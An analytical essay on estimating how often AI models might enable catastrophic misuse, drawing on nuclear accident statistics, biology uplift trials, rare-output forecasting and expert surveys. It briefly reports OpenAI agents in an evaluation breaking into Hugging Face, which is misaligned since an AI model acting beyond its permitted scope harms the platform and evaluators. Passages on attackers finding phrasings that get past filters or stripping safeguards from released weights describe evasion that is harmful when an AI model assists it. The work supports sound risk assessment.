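Pooling many copies of a system lengthens its operating record. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) gives the example of the Airbus A320 series, which had made over 62 million flights. If a certain kind of software failure had never occurred on those flights, the rule of three would put its probability below about one in 20 million per flight. Language models accumulate uses much faster than aircraft accumulate flights, so the bound per use is very small.

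This gain disappears when we estimate the danger to the public. With N uses a year for n years, the bound is 3/(Nn) per use, so the bound for next year's N uses is again 3/n events. Growth in use raises the bound. If use doubled every year, the past four years would contain 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 units of use and the next year 16, so the bound for that year would be 16 × 3/15, or 3.2 events.

Pooling operating records across deployments can help bound the risk of a small one. If risk is proportional to use, a deployment that handles a thousandth of all use has a thousandth of the pooled bound. That assumption is doubtful for deliberate misuse, because a few malicious users account for nearly all of the danger. A small service for biologists might attract more of them than a general chatbot with a thousand times the traffic.

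A stronger reply is that assessors usually know how a system was built and what its safeguards are, and Bayesian statistics can combine this knowledge with the operating record. This usually requires a full probability distribution for the unknown failure rate, which nobody can justify. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference, which needs much less. An assessor might state only a confidence θ that the failure rate is below some ambitious goal ε. The method then finds the lowest final confidence that any distribution consistent with this statement would give.

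When no failures have occurred, the worst case puts the assessor's remaining doubt just above the tolerable limit p, where clean operation does least to refute it. After n clean years, the confidence that the frequency is within the limit is then

C = θe^(−εn) / [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)].

Prior confidence in the safety of self-driving cars can greatly reduce the number of miles needed to demonstrate it. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) discuss showing with 95% confidence that such cars kill no more people per mile than the average American driver. A classical test needs 275 million miles without a death, but an assessor who is already 90% confident that the cars are 100 times safer than the target needs only 69 million.

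The same formula applies to catastrophic misuse, with the limit at the Class I boundary. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that the frequency is below one in ten million per year, a hundred times lower than the limit. Reaching 95% confidence would take about 75,000 clean years rather than 300,000. Four clean years would raise the assessor's confidence only from 90% to 90.0004%, so the assessor has to justify the initial belief from some other source.

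All of these calculations treat uses or years as independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) drops that assumption and shows that, if the prior evidence is weak, a conservative assessor can become less confident as failure-free runs accumulate. This is a reason for caution about counting the large number of harmless conversations people have with language models as evidence of safety, because many of them closely resemble one another.

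Bishop and colleagues also suggest that a manufacturer estimate the probability of no accident over a limited period, rather than try to prove a lifetime accident rate. It can start with a small fleet of cars and expand it only as fast as accident-free operation justifies. AI developers can do something similar by giving a new model to selected customers first, which reduces the number of people who could misuse it. But a small fleet also limits how many people can die, whereas one user in a small AI pilot might be enough for a catastrophic attack. A developer also needs to be able to stop a staged release, which it can't do after publishing the model's weights.

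### The nuclear record

Nuclear power is one of the few fields where calculated accident frequencies can be compared with experience, because engineers calculated how often reactor cores would be damaged and several accidents then happened. They used probabilistic risk assessment, which combines the probabilities of the separate failures that could lead to an accident. Core damage means that the fuel has overheated badly enough to release dangerous amounts of radioactive material if the other barriers fail.

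Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, counted eight core-damage accidents at commercial reactors in 15,247 reactor-years, or about one in 1,900 reactor-years. Areva had calculated a frequency of about seven in ten million per reactor-year for its new EPR reactor, and Westinghouse about five in ten million for its AP1000. The observed frequency was roughly 700 times Areva's figure and 1,000 times Westinghouse's. Raju concluded that the record rules out such figures with extremely high confidence, even if safety standards improved exponentially over time.

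However, none of the eight accidents happened in an EPR or an AP1000. Raju's allowance for improving standards covers gradual progress, but it is a weaker answer to a manufacturer that claims its design removes the causes of earlier accidents. The comparison is fairer for reactors already in operation. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016) reviewed calculations for 61 American reactors. The results ranged from 4 in a million to 100 in a million per reactor-year, with a median of about 50 in a million. Estimates from accident records ranged from 100 in a million to 2,000 in a million.

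Much of the spread in the second range comes from decisions about what to count. The table combines Raju's figures with several that Siu and colleagues collected:

| Accidents included | Number | Frequency per 10,000 reactor-years |
|---|---|---|
| Core damage at any reactor ever connected to a grid | 11 | 8 |
| Significant melting of fuel at commercial reactors | 8 | 5 |
| The same, with the three Fukushima reactors as one accident | 6 | 4 |
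| Only the highest level on the international severity scale | 4 | 3 |
| The top three levels, with Fukushima as one accident | 3 | 2 |

Raju counts the Fukushima reactors separately because each contributes its own years of operation to the denominator. They could instead be counted once, since a single tsunami disabled all three and the accidents were hardly independent. The estimate depends even more on which reactors are included. Restricting the count to boiling-water reactors with containments like those at Fukushima gives three accidents in 1,900 reactor-years, which is the source of the figure of two in 1,000.

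Siu and colleagues at the NRC object that all of these estimates treat reactors as interchangeable across countries, designs and decades. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), a statistical study of a larger set of accidents, reports a similar argument that the rate cannot be constant because the industry has kept learning from its accidents. Siu and colleagues consider worldwide statistics too coarse for regulatory decisions, but they grant that a large gap between the statistics and the models is a useful reason to re-examine the models.

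Limiting the record to similar plants makes it more relevant but leaves less data. American light-water reactors had one core-damage accident, at Three Mile Island, in about 3,840 reactor-years. From this, Siu and colleagues derive a 90% range of one in 100,000 to eight in 10,000 per reactor-year. The median calculated for American plants, five in 100,000, falls inside that range, but the range is too wide to confirm or refute the calculations.

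The most relevant case for AI is an accident that American nuclear plants have never had, a large release of radioactivity before people nearby can evacuate. The 90% range for its rate runs from two in a billion to one in 10,000 per reactor-year, a factor of 50,000. Siu and colleagues warn that this result depends heavily on the assumptions made before looking at the data. For example, the rule of three, which assumes only a constant rate, gives an upper bound of about eight in 10,000, eight times theirs.

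Although the nuclear industry has clear definitions, a reliable count of reactor-years and several accidents to study, its statistical estimates still differ by a factor of twenty. That is more than the whole of Class II in the catastrophic column of the IEC matrix, which spans a factor of ten.

### Counting precursors

If catastrophes are too rare to count, an analyst can count the events that might have become catastrophes. The NRC does this in its Accident Sequence Precursor Program. When a plant loses a safety system or suffers some other serious fault, analysts estimate the conditional probability that the event would have led to core damage. Adding these probabilities over all precursors and dividing by the operating time gives an estimated frequency:

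f ≈ (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ) / T.

If 1,000 reactor-years produced 20 precursors, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of leading to core damage, the estimated frequency of core damage would be two per 100,000 reactor-years, even if no accident had occurred. The method can also reveal a change in that frequency much sooner than an accident count can, because it uses many more events.

A nuclear analyst can take the conditional probabilities from a model of the plant that shows which barriers remained. For AI, a precursor might be a user who got past a model's safeguards and obtained instructions for growing a pathogen. To use the formula, an analyst would need the probability that this user would have gone on to kill thousands of people. If one analyst puts it at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 10 million, their estimates of the frequency will differ by a factor of 10,000, even if they count the same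 precursors.

The meaning of a precursor can also change over time. Companies that test self-driving cars record "disengagements", when a human driver takes over. Zhao and colleagues consider trends in these takeovers useful for planning but unsuitable as a basis for safety claims. A car that hands over control less often may have become safer, or it may have become worse at recognising danger. Similarly, blocked requests to a language model may fall because users are making fewer harmful requests or because they are finding better ways around the filter.

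### What AI records contain

Public collections such as the AI Incident Database are useful for learning what sorts of harm occur. They rely largely on news reports, so the number of entries depends on what journalists notice and what victims disclose, and plots that police stop quietly may never appear. They also do not record how often models are used. A hundred reported frauds could come from a million uses of a model or from a billion, and these imply very different rates.

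Developers see more of what happens on their own services. Their misuse reports describe accounts they have banned for fraud, hacking or influence operations, sometimes in detail. But a developer can report only what it detects, and it chooses which cases to publish. A rise in bans may reflect more misuse or better detection. Once a developer closes an account, it usually cannot find out whether the user would have succeeded or moved to another model. It also cannot see what people do with downloaded weights on their own computers.

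Mandatory reporting removes some of this discretion. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the authorities. It defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. That definition makes reports more comparable, but it leaves out the foiled attempts that precursor counting would need most.

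Incomplete records also raise the rule-of-three bound, from 3/n to 3/(dn) if investigators would recognise AI's part in only a fraction d of attacks. For mass-casualty attacks the correction is probably modest, because the attack itself would be noticed even if AI's role was not. If d is one half, the bound after four years is 1.5 per year instead of 0.75. For failed attempts, d could be very small, and nobody has a good estimate of it.

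Operating records are much better evidence about common misuse than about catastrophes. A developer with consistent definitions and a known volume of use could measure how often people use its service for fraud and whether a new safeguard reduces that rate. Those figures belong in the less severe columns of a matrix, where harm is frequent enough to measure.

### Records from a different world

The calculation of 0.75 per year assumes that the past four years were alike, but during that time developers replaced their models many times, gave them tools and let them work with less supervision. If only the current generation counts as the same system, the record is far shorter. For a model released three months ago, the upper bound is 12 events per year.

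An analyst could still count the older record as partial evidence. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, calculated how much evidence winter driving provides about a self-driving car's safety in summer in the same city. In their example, the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, and 80% confident at the outset that the car has a very low failure rate in each season. A thousand failure-free winter scenarios then provide only as much evidence as about 120 failure-free summer ones. Adding more winter driving eventually stops helping, because it cannot remove the doubt about whether the seasons are comparable.

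That case is favourable because the car itself did not change, and the assessor had weather and traffic data to support the belief that summer was no worse. The paper leaves software updates to future work. A new AI model changes both the system and its uses, and greater capability could make misuse more dangerous. Better safeguards could reduce that danger, but attackers adapt to them. The method gives the old record no credit unless there are grounds for believing that the new situation is no worse.

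Some events have no earlier record from which to estimate their frequency. One example occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluator METR examined the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026).

Even well-measured frequencies can change quickly. If researchers with new AI tools doubled the number of software vulnerabilities recorded in a year, from 50,000 to 100,000, and attackers still exploited 1.4% of them, the number exploited would rise from 700 to 1,400. A forecast based on the previous year's count would be half the actual number.

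A forecast based on the share would be correct if it used the right number of flaws. This suggests looking for rates per opportunity, which may stay stable even when yearly totals change. The equivalent forecast for catastrophic misuse would multiply the number of serious attempts by the proportion that succeed. Operating records supply neither figure, because no attempt with AI has succeeded and nobody knows how many people have tried.

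## What model tests and human trials measure

The frequency of successful misuse is the number of attempts per year, A, multiplied by the probability that an attempt succeeds, s:

f = A × s.

Experiments can provide some evidence about s. Researchers can give a model difficult tasks, measure how much it helps people in a laboratory, or try to get past its safeguards. These experiments don't measure A, because the experimenter decides who takes part and what they attempt. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) gave each participant a type of weapon, a target and an invented life story with a motive, so their study began after the decision to attack. AI might also change A, for example by convincing more people that an attack is within their reach.

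Experiments cannot measure s directly either, because the values that matter are too small. With one attempt a year, s must be below one in 100,000 to keep the risk out of Class I. By the rule of three, a trial would need about 300,000 participants, all of whom failed, to show this. Researchers instead use easier tasks and compare success rates with and without AI. The ratio of the two rates measures uplift, which is how much an AI system raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with other available tools. If A stays the same, a tenfold uplift moves a risk up one row of the matrix, but the ratio does not show which row the risk started in.

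### Why a test score is not a probability of harm

A capability evaluation scores a model on a fixed set of tasks. In the Virology Capabilities Test, the model must pick out every true statement about a practical laboratory problem. Experts who could use the internet but not AI averaged about 22%. Anthropic reports that its Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 58%.

That figure is an average over questions that the test's designers chose. It does not mean that a user has a 58% chance of making a virus, and nobody has established how the score relates to a user's chance of success. METR (2026) points out in an essay on biology trials that developers could once rule out some risks because models did worse than experts. Now that models beat experts on most of these tests, a high score does not show how large the risk is.

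Some scores may not accurately measure even the task being tested. Anthropic tests whether a model can design DNA that would pass the safety checks of companies that make DNA to order. Mythos 5.1 met every criterion for one of ten pathogens, but Anthropic warns that the automatic grading may reject workable designs and accept unworkable ones.

In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, a study for the European Commission's research service, Vanschoren (2025) argues that high capability does not necessarily mean high risk, and that a model below the frontier can still be dangerous in a particular field. Vanschoren still recommends using capability scores as one trigger for more expensive safety tests. This is sensible because a screening test only has to identify the models that need closer study.

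Even as a screen, a test can miss what a model can do, a problem known as under-elicitation. The model may refuse the task, or the tester may write poor prompts or leave out useful tools. Anthropic tests versions of its models trained without the usual refusals, though these still refuse occasionally. Missing tools are harder to deal with because outsiders keep building new ones after release. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), software built around a model can make it more capable and can enable help that the model alone would have withheld.

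Under-elicitation makes a model look less dangerous than it is. Written tests often have the opposite effect because they leave out manual skill, obtaining materials and avoiding the police, all of which real tasks can require, and the two errors may not cancel out.

### Trials with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest laboratory trial so far, held in the summer of 2025. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety filters turned off. The other had only the internet. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. The main outcome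 was completion of all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them, as did 5 of the 76 without it.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a very different result for tasks done entirely on computers. In the study, 57 novices worked on questions and coding problems from eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten alternated between working with and without AI, and the other 47 worked under only one of these conditions.

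| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Estimated effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues: all three core tasks, as observed | 5.2% | 6.6% | Risk ratio 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Hong and colleagues: all three core tasks, statistical model | – | – | Risk ratio 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 |
| Hong and colleagues: a typical single task, statistical model | – | – | Risk ratio 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |
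| Zhang and colleagues: accuracy on computer-based tasks | about 17% | about 5% | Odds ratio 4.16 | 2.63 to 6.87 |

Zhang and colleagues report that novices were 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. The ratio of the accuracies is about 3.4, and the difference is 12 percentage points. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a primary term partly because the word does not specify which quantity a study estimates. The ratio of success probabilities is the relevant quantity for the frequency of attacks.

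The laboratory result is weak evidence that AI made no difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish, and the forecasters surveyed by Parry, Williams and colleagues in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* were also too optimistic. With so few completions, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The AI group also showed signs of a modest benefit. It was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked and succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

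The trial makes a very large effect on novices unlikely, at least for those models and tasks. An uplift of 2.62, the top of the interval for a typical task, is less than half a tenfold band on a logarithmic scale. It would change a risk's class only if the risk was already close to a boundary. But a real attack has many stages, and gains can multiply across them. If each of five stages independently became 1.42 times more likely to succeed, the whole attack would become almost six times more likely to succeed. The estimate of 1.32 for the three core tasks shows no such compounding, but it is based on nine completions.

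The internet group's 6.6% success rate is not an estimate of s either, because the laboratory was fully equipped, some tasks were simpler than in real work, and participants did not have to combine the stages into a single project.

### Skilled attackers and newer models

A null result in novices is weak evidence about the total risk if skilled attackers account for most of it. Suppose ten novices a year make a serious attempt, each with a one-in-a-million chance of success, while skilled groups make one attempt every ten years with a one-in-1,000 chance. The novices contribute an average of one successful attack every 100,000 years, and the skilled groups one every 10,000 years. Doubling the novices' chance of success would raise the total frequency by 9%, compared with 91% for doubling the skilled groups' chance.

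Hong and colleagues suggest that skilled users may get more from a model because they ask better questions and notice wrong answers, though they also have less to learn. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* predicts that experts in neighbouring fields will use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge, while specialists will gain mainly speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting.

The trials with trained biologists are small and test only written plans. In testing Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, Anthropic gave biologists with doctorates 16 hours to write a protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked 18 critical points, and an error on any one of them would make the procedure fail. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical errors, so the average user got about three quarters of the points right but still had a protocol that would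 not work. They did significantly better than a control group of six people who had only the internet. Ten people using an older model averaged 6.6 critical errors.

Nobody in the trial produced a complete protocol, but 12 failures out of 12 are compatible with a success rate of up to 22% at 95% confidence. A real attacker could also correct mistakes after a failed experiment. However, Anthropic stresses that even a perfect protocol would be hard to carry out.

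An exercise with Mythos 5.1 tested whether AI can replace specialist knowledge. Five teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using language models, planned how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Two of the five biologists specialized in plant disease. Graders could not reliably tell which teams had a specialist, and seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model. But every team had the model, so there was no control group for calculating uplift. Anthropic judged that a version of the previous model, Mythos 5, without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but it gave no figure for the increase.

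Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, studied people with some scientific education but no expertise. One group wrote attack plans with a model from the start, another used only a search engine, and a third wrote plans without the model and then revised them with it. Experts who did not know which group a plan came from judged its accuracy, completeness and probability of causing mass casualties. Some plans written with AI contained instructions as good as an expert's, but the researchers confirmed a material uplift only for radiological weapons. The experts' probability estimates are the closest any of these trials comes to measuring s, but they are opinions about plans that nobody carried out, so they share the weaknesses of other expert judgement.

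Trial results also go out of date quickly. Four new frontier models came out while Hong and colleagues were running their trial. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) reviews the participants' conversations and reports that the 2025 models often gave wrong advice, such as recommending the wrong DNA fragments. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. If bad advice was part of why novices failed, a repeat of the trial could show a larger effect. It might also show that manual skill is still the main obstacle, and only a new trial can settle this. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year, though it accepts that this suits only models whose developers can tighten safeguards after release.

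### Forecasting rare outputs

A developer may test a model on a thousand requests and then serve billions. A harmful answer that never appeared in testing could still appear in use. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict such answers from a small test. They rely on the fact that a model's answers vary at random, so a request that it usually refuses may still succeed once in a million tries. The chance that a given request produces the harmful behaviour is its elicitation probability, p. The method has four steps:

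1. Estimate p for each of m test requests, either by sampling many answers or by calculating the probability of a particular harmful answer.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + c, where S is the fraction of requests that score at least ψ.
4. Extend the line to S = 1/n to forecast the worst of n requests, and convert the score back with p = e^(−e^(−ψ)).

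The line in step 3 comes from extreme value theory, which describes how the largest values in a sample behave. Along this line, ln p shrinks toward zero by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose the worst request in a hundred has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the worst in a thousand has a probability of one in 10,000. The exponent has gone from −6 to −4, so each tenfold increase in n multiplies it by two thirds. The forecast is then 10^(−2.7), or about one in 460, for the worst of 10,000 requests and about one in 60 for the worst of 100,000.

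Jones and colleagues checked the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Their forecasts of the worst request were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. The average error across all the forecasts was a factor of about 50, so some misses were much larger than ten. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the test requests, had an average error of a factor of about 250 and was too low 72% of the time.

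Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific sentence, which is quick to compute but misses other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller test that sampled whole answers and looked for a key word, the average error for the worst request fell to a factor of about 1.5. These are good results for events absent from the test, but the largest extrapolation was a factor of a thousand, and going from a thousand test requests to a billion real ones would be a factor of a million.

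### From one query to a year of queries

If request i has elicitation probability pᵢ, the expected number of harmful answers is the sum of the pᵢ. If the answers are independent, the probability of at least one is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

A hypothetical service handles a billion requests a day, or 365 billion a year. If one in ten million seeks help with a weapon, it receives 36,500 such requests a year. If the elicitation probability (the chance that such a request gets a harmful answer) averages one in 1,000, the model would be expected to give 36.5 harmful answers a year, and at least one is almost certain.

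Estimating the frequency of successful attacks from the number of harmful answers requires two more factors, the share of those answers that lead to a serious attempt and the share of attempts that succeed. If one harmful answer in 1,000 leads to a serious attempt, and one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, the frequency of successful attacks is 3.65 in a million per year, which is Class II. Jones and colleagues used 1,000 test requests to forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer, and their forecasts were wrong by an average factor of about 20. An error of that size in the number of harmful answers would put the result in Class I or Class III. The two added factors are even less certain, and model tests don't measure them.

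The chance of at least one harmful answer also depends on whether the answers are correlated. Suppose the expected number of harmful answers is 0.5. If they are independent, the chance of at least one is 39%. The same average could also come from a 0.1% chance that the model has a hidden flaw that would produce 500 harmful answers. The chance of at least one is then 0.1%, but the consequences would be far worse if the flaw existed.

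Deliberate search causes a more serious problem because it changes the probabilities. If one phrasing in 100,000 always works and the rest never do, the average elicitation probability is one in 100,000, and a test of 1,000 random requests has a 99% chance of finding nothing. But an attacker who discovers the phrasing, or reads it on a forum, succeeds every time. Jones and colleagues drew their test and deployment requests from the same source and did not study attackers who adapt, so their method is better suited to failures that occur by chance in ordinary use than to failures people search for.

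### Safeguards and the success factor

Most uplift trials in biology use models with safeguards turned off or reduced, so they estimate what an attacker could do after getting past them. To estimate s for an actual deployment, a developer also needs the probability g that an attacker does get past. If s₀ is the chance of success without the model and s₁ the chance with its full help, then

s = s₀ + g(s₁ − s₀).

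If full help raises an attacker's chance of success from one to four in 100,000, and one attacker in ten gets past the safeguards, the average chance is 1.3 in 100,000. This assumes that every attacker has the same chance, g, of getting past the safeguards, but the attackers best able to use the help may also be the best at getting it.

Safeguard tests provide evidence about g, but they often count requests rather than people. If a filter has a 99% chance of catching each harmful request, independently of the others, someone who sends 100 of them has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. If the developer closes the account after the first catch, the chance of getting any through from that account is 1%. A useful test has to cover the whole system, including how quickly the developer responds and how easily a banned user can return.

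Zhang and colleagues found that 89.6% of participants with AI showed no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards, and concluded that the safeguards of the time hardly reduced misuse. That conclusion may be too strong, because the participants were answering test questions, many of which a student might ask and a developer might reasonably allow. Anthropic has since described a system for Claude Fable 5 in which smaller models screen for dangerous biology requests and send them to a less capable model. An attacker whom the system catches can still get some help, so the system lowers s₁ for that person, but not all the way to s₀.

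The value of g also depends on how the model is deployed. People who download a model's weights can remove its safeguards and try as often as they like without anyone noticing, so g is close to 1. In the example above, releasing the weights would raise s from 1.3 to nearly 4 in 100,000, even though the model's scores on capability tests would stay the same.

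## What expert surveys and forecasts add

Tests and trials leave large gaps in any estimate of catastrophic misuse, especially the number of serious attempts per year. One way to fill them is expert elicitation, which means asking knowledgeable people for their own probabilities. The answers are opinions, but they are in the units the matrix uses, and an expert can weigh attackers' motives, laboratory skill and police work together.

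### From many opinions to one number

A usable question specifies an event, a size and a period, such as "Will a human-caused epidemic kill more than 100,000 people in 2028?" Experts who answer it are all judging the same event, and the answer can be checked in 2029. If the question were "Will AI cause a pandemic?", each expert would imagine a different event. Interviewers also follow protocols that limit known biases. For example, many ask for the lowest and highest plausible values before the best guess, because people tend to stay close to the first number they think of.

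Training and teamwork also improve forecasts. *Two directions for research on forecasting* describes the methods of the Good Judgment Project, which competed in a forecasting tournament run for the US intelligence agencies. Its forecasters spent about an hour reading about probability, including how to start from base rates and update on evidence, and some then worked in teams. The best predictions came from small teams of "superforecasters", the people with the best records, after their forecasts were statistically adjusted by a method called extremizing.

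The rule for combining answers matters far more for rare events than for common ones. Suppose 99 experts put the annual probability of an attack at one in 20 million and one expert puts it at 1%. The median is one in 20 million, which is "incredible" and Class IV. The mean is about one in 10,000, which is Class I. The matrix doesn't specify which to use, but the mean is better if the dissenter may know something the others don't, and the median is better if the dissenter was careless.

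Extremizing moves a combined forecast away from 50%. The reasoning is that each forecaster has only part of the evidence, so the average is too timid. A common version raises the odds to a power a:

p′ = pᵃ / [pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ].

With a = 2, a forecast of 70% becomes 84%, but a forecast of 0.3% becomes about nine in a million. If these are annual probabilities, the risk drops from Class I to Class II. Such a correction has succeeded on political questions with probabilities in the tens of per cent, but that is no reason to trust it for probabilities as small as 0.3%.

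### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

The most relevant survey comes from the Forecasting Research Institute. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters for the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59% had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Respondents gave one forecast for the world as they expected it to be and others for worlds where AI had reached particular capabilities.

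According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, the median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3%. This rose to 1.5% if AI matched the best team of experts on the Virology Capabilities Test. The median was 1.25% in a scenario where AI enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if governments also required AI companies to keep their weights private and guard against attempts to bypass safeguards, and required companies that make DNA to order to screen their customers and orders. The superforecasters' results were similar.

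In a later survey, published in 2026, Parry and colleagues put a similar question to 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The event they asked about also included outbreaks that cause a trillion dollars in damage. The median forecast was again 0.3%, but a quarter of respondents gave 0.005% or less and a quarter gave 1% or more, so the middle half of the answers spanned a factor of 200. Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again after learning that AI had not measurably helped novices in a laboratory trial. Twenty-six lowered their forecast, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%.

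At probabilities this small, the yearly frequency is almost the same number:

| Forecast for 2028 | Probability | Events per year | Likelihood category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 survey: baseline | 0.3% | 3 in 1,000 | Frequent |
| 2025 survey: AI matches top virology team | 1.5% | 15 in 1,000 | Frequent |
| 2025 survey: AI lets half of non-experts make influenza | 1.25% | 13 in 1,000 | Frequent |
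| 2025 survey: the same, with both safeguards | 0.4% | 4 in 1,000 | Frequent |
| Later survey: lower quartile | 0.005% | 5 in 100,000 | Occasional |
| Later survey: median | 0.3% | 3 in 1,000 | Frequent |
| Later survey: upper quartile | 1% | 10 in 1,000 | Frequent |
| Later survey: median after the trial results | 0.2% | 2 in 1,000 | Frequent |

Every row is Class I. Even the lower quartile is five times the Class I boundary, so at least three quarters of the respondents in the later survey would have agreed on the class, even though their estimates differed by large factors. This is a strength of coarse categories. The drawback is that safeguards that cut the risk by two thirds leave it in the same cell.

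These figures cover the whole world, not a single deployment, and Parry and colleagues' definition of "human-caused" includes accidental laboratory leaks as well as attacks. The difference between two forecasts is more informative. If AI's progress on the virology test caused the rise from 0.3% to 1.5%, it would add 12 events per 1,000 years. Each deployment's equal share of that increase would fall in Class I unless there were more than 1,200 deployments. An equal division is unrealistic, though, because the most capable models and those with the weakest safeguards would presumably account for most of the increase.

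The two surveys are also hard to reconcile. OpenAI's o3 model matched a group of top virologists on the test in April 2025, so anyone who accepted the earlier experts' conditional forecast should then have put the risk at about 1.5%. The later panel, surveyed after that result, still gave a median of 0.3%. The panels had different members, which could explain some of the gap. The first group may also have overestimated what a test score implies, or the second may not have taken the result into account. In a smaller exercise, six experts and five superforecasters gave figures closer to the first survey's, with medians similar to the rise from 0.15% to 1.0% a year modelled in *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*.

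### One researcher's estimate of extinction

Individual experts also publish estimates, and some are much higher. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. Hubinger backed the concern of Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over fears that AI could cause human extinction. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the surge of public attention that followed the resignation.

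If the danger were constant, the yearly frequency f would satisfy

1 − e^(−10f) = 0.10, so f = −ln(0.9) / 10 ≈ 0.0105.

Hubinger's estimate of "over 10%" works out to a minimum of about 1% per year, which is ten times the threshold for "frequent" and a thousand times the Class I boundary.

The calculation is correct, but it is of very little use for tiering a deployment. Hubinger's estimate covers AI as a whole over ten years, including systems that nobody has built yet. Gaydio's *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* quotes Hubinger as saying that "the risk from present models is low" and that the worry is superintelligence, which could arise if AI used its abilities to build smarter versions of itself. An assessor who cited the 10% to put a current chatbot in Class I would contradict the figure's source. The danger Hubinger describes is also a loss of human control, whereas catastrophic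 misuse requires a person who intends the harm.

A constant rate also fits this view poorly. If nearly all of the risk fell in the second half of the decade, it would be about 2% per year then and close to zero now. The matrix cannot represent a risk that is expected to rise, so an assessor would have to assign a class for each period.

Axios also reports an estimate of 10% to 20% from Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, and one as high as 20% from Elon Musk. These estimates have no time period, so they cannot be converted into frequencies, but the choice of period would hardly change the risk class. Even 10% over a century is slightly more than one in 1,000 per year, which is still "frequent".

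A 1% annual risk of extinction and the epidemic in the 2025 survey therefore fall in the same cell of the matrix. With a world population of eight billion, the extinction risk amounts to about 80 million expected deaths per year, while the epidemic risk, at the baseline of 0.3%, amounts to at least 300.

### What forecasters have got wrong

Most participants in the 2025 survey thought AI would not match the top virology team until after 2030. AI had matched it before the survey was published. The experts correctly identified a capability they considered dangerous, but they misjudged its arrival by at least five years. A regulator who followed their advice and planned stricter safeguards for 2030 would have introduced them too late.

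In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, a writer on AI who was more bullish than most, had himself predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carry a million-dollar prize, was about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026 and had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October.

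Todd gives two reasons for the mistakes. In early 2025 it was unclear whether a recent acceleration would last, so many forecasts, including Todd's, fell between the old trend and the new one. Todd had also misread how scores grow. On a steady logarithmic trend, a rise from 2% to 4% is the same size step as a rise from 10% to 20%, so a test on which AI scores very low can be nearly solved a few steps later.

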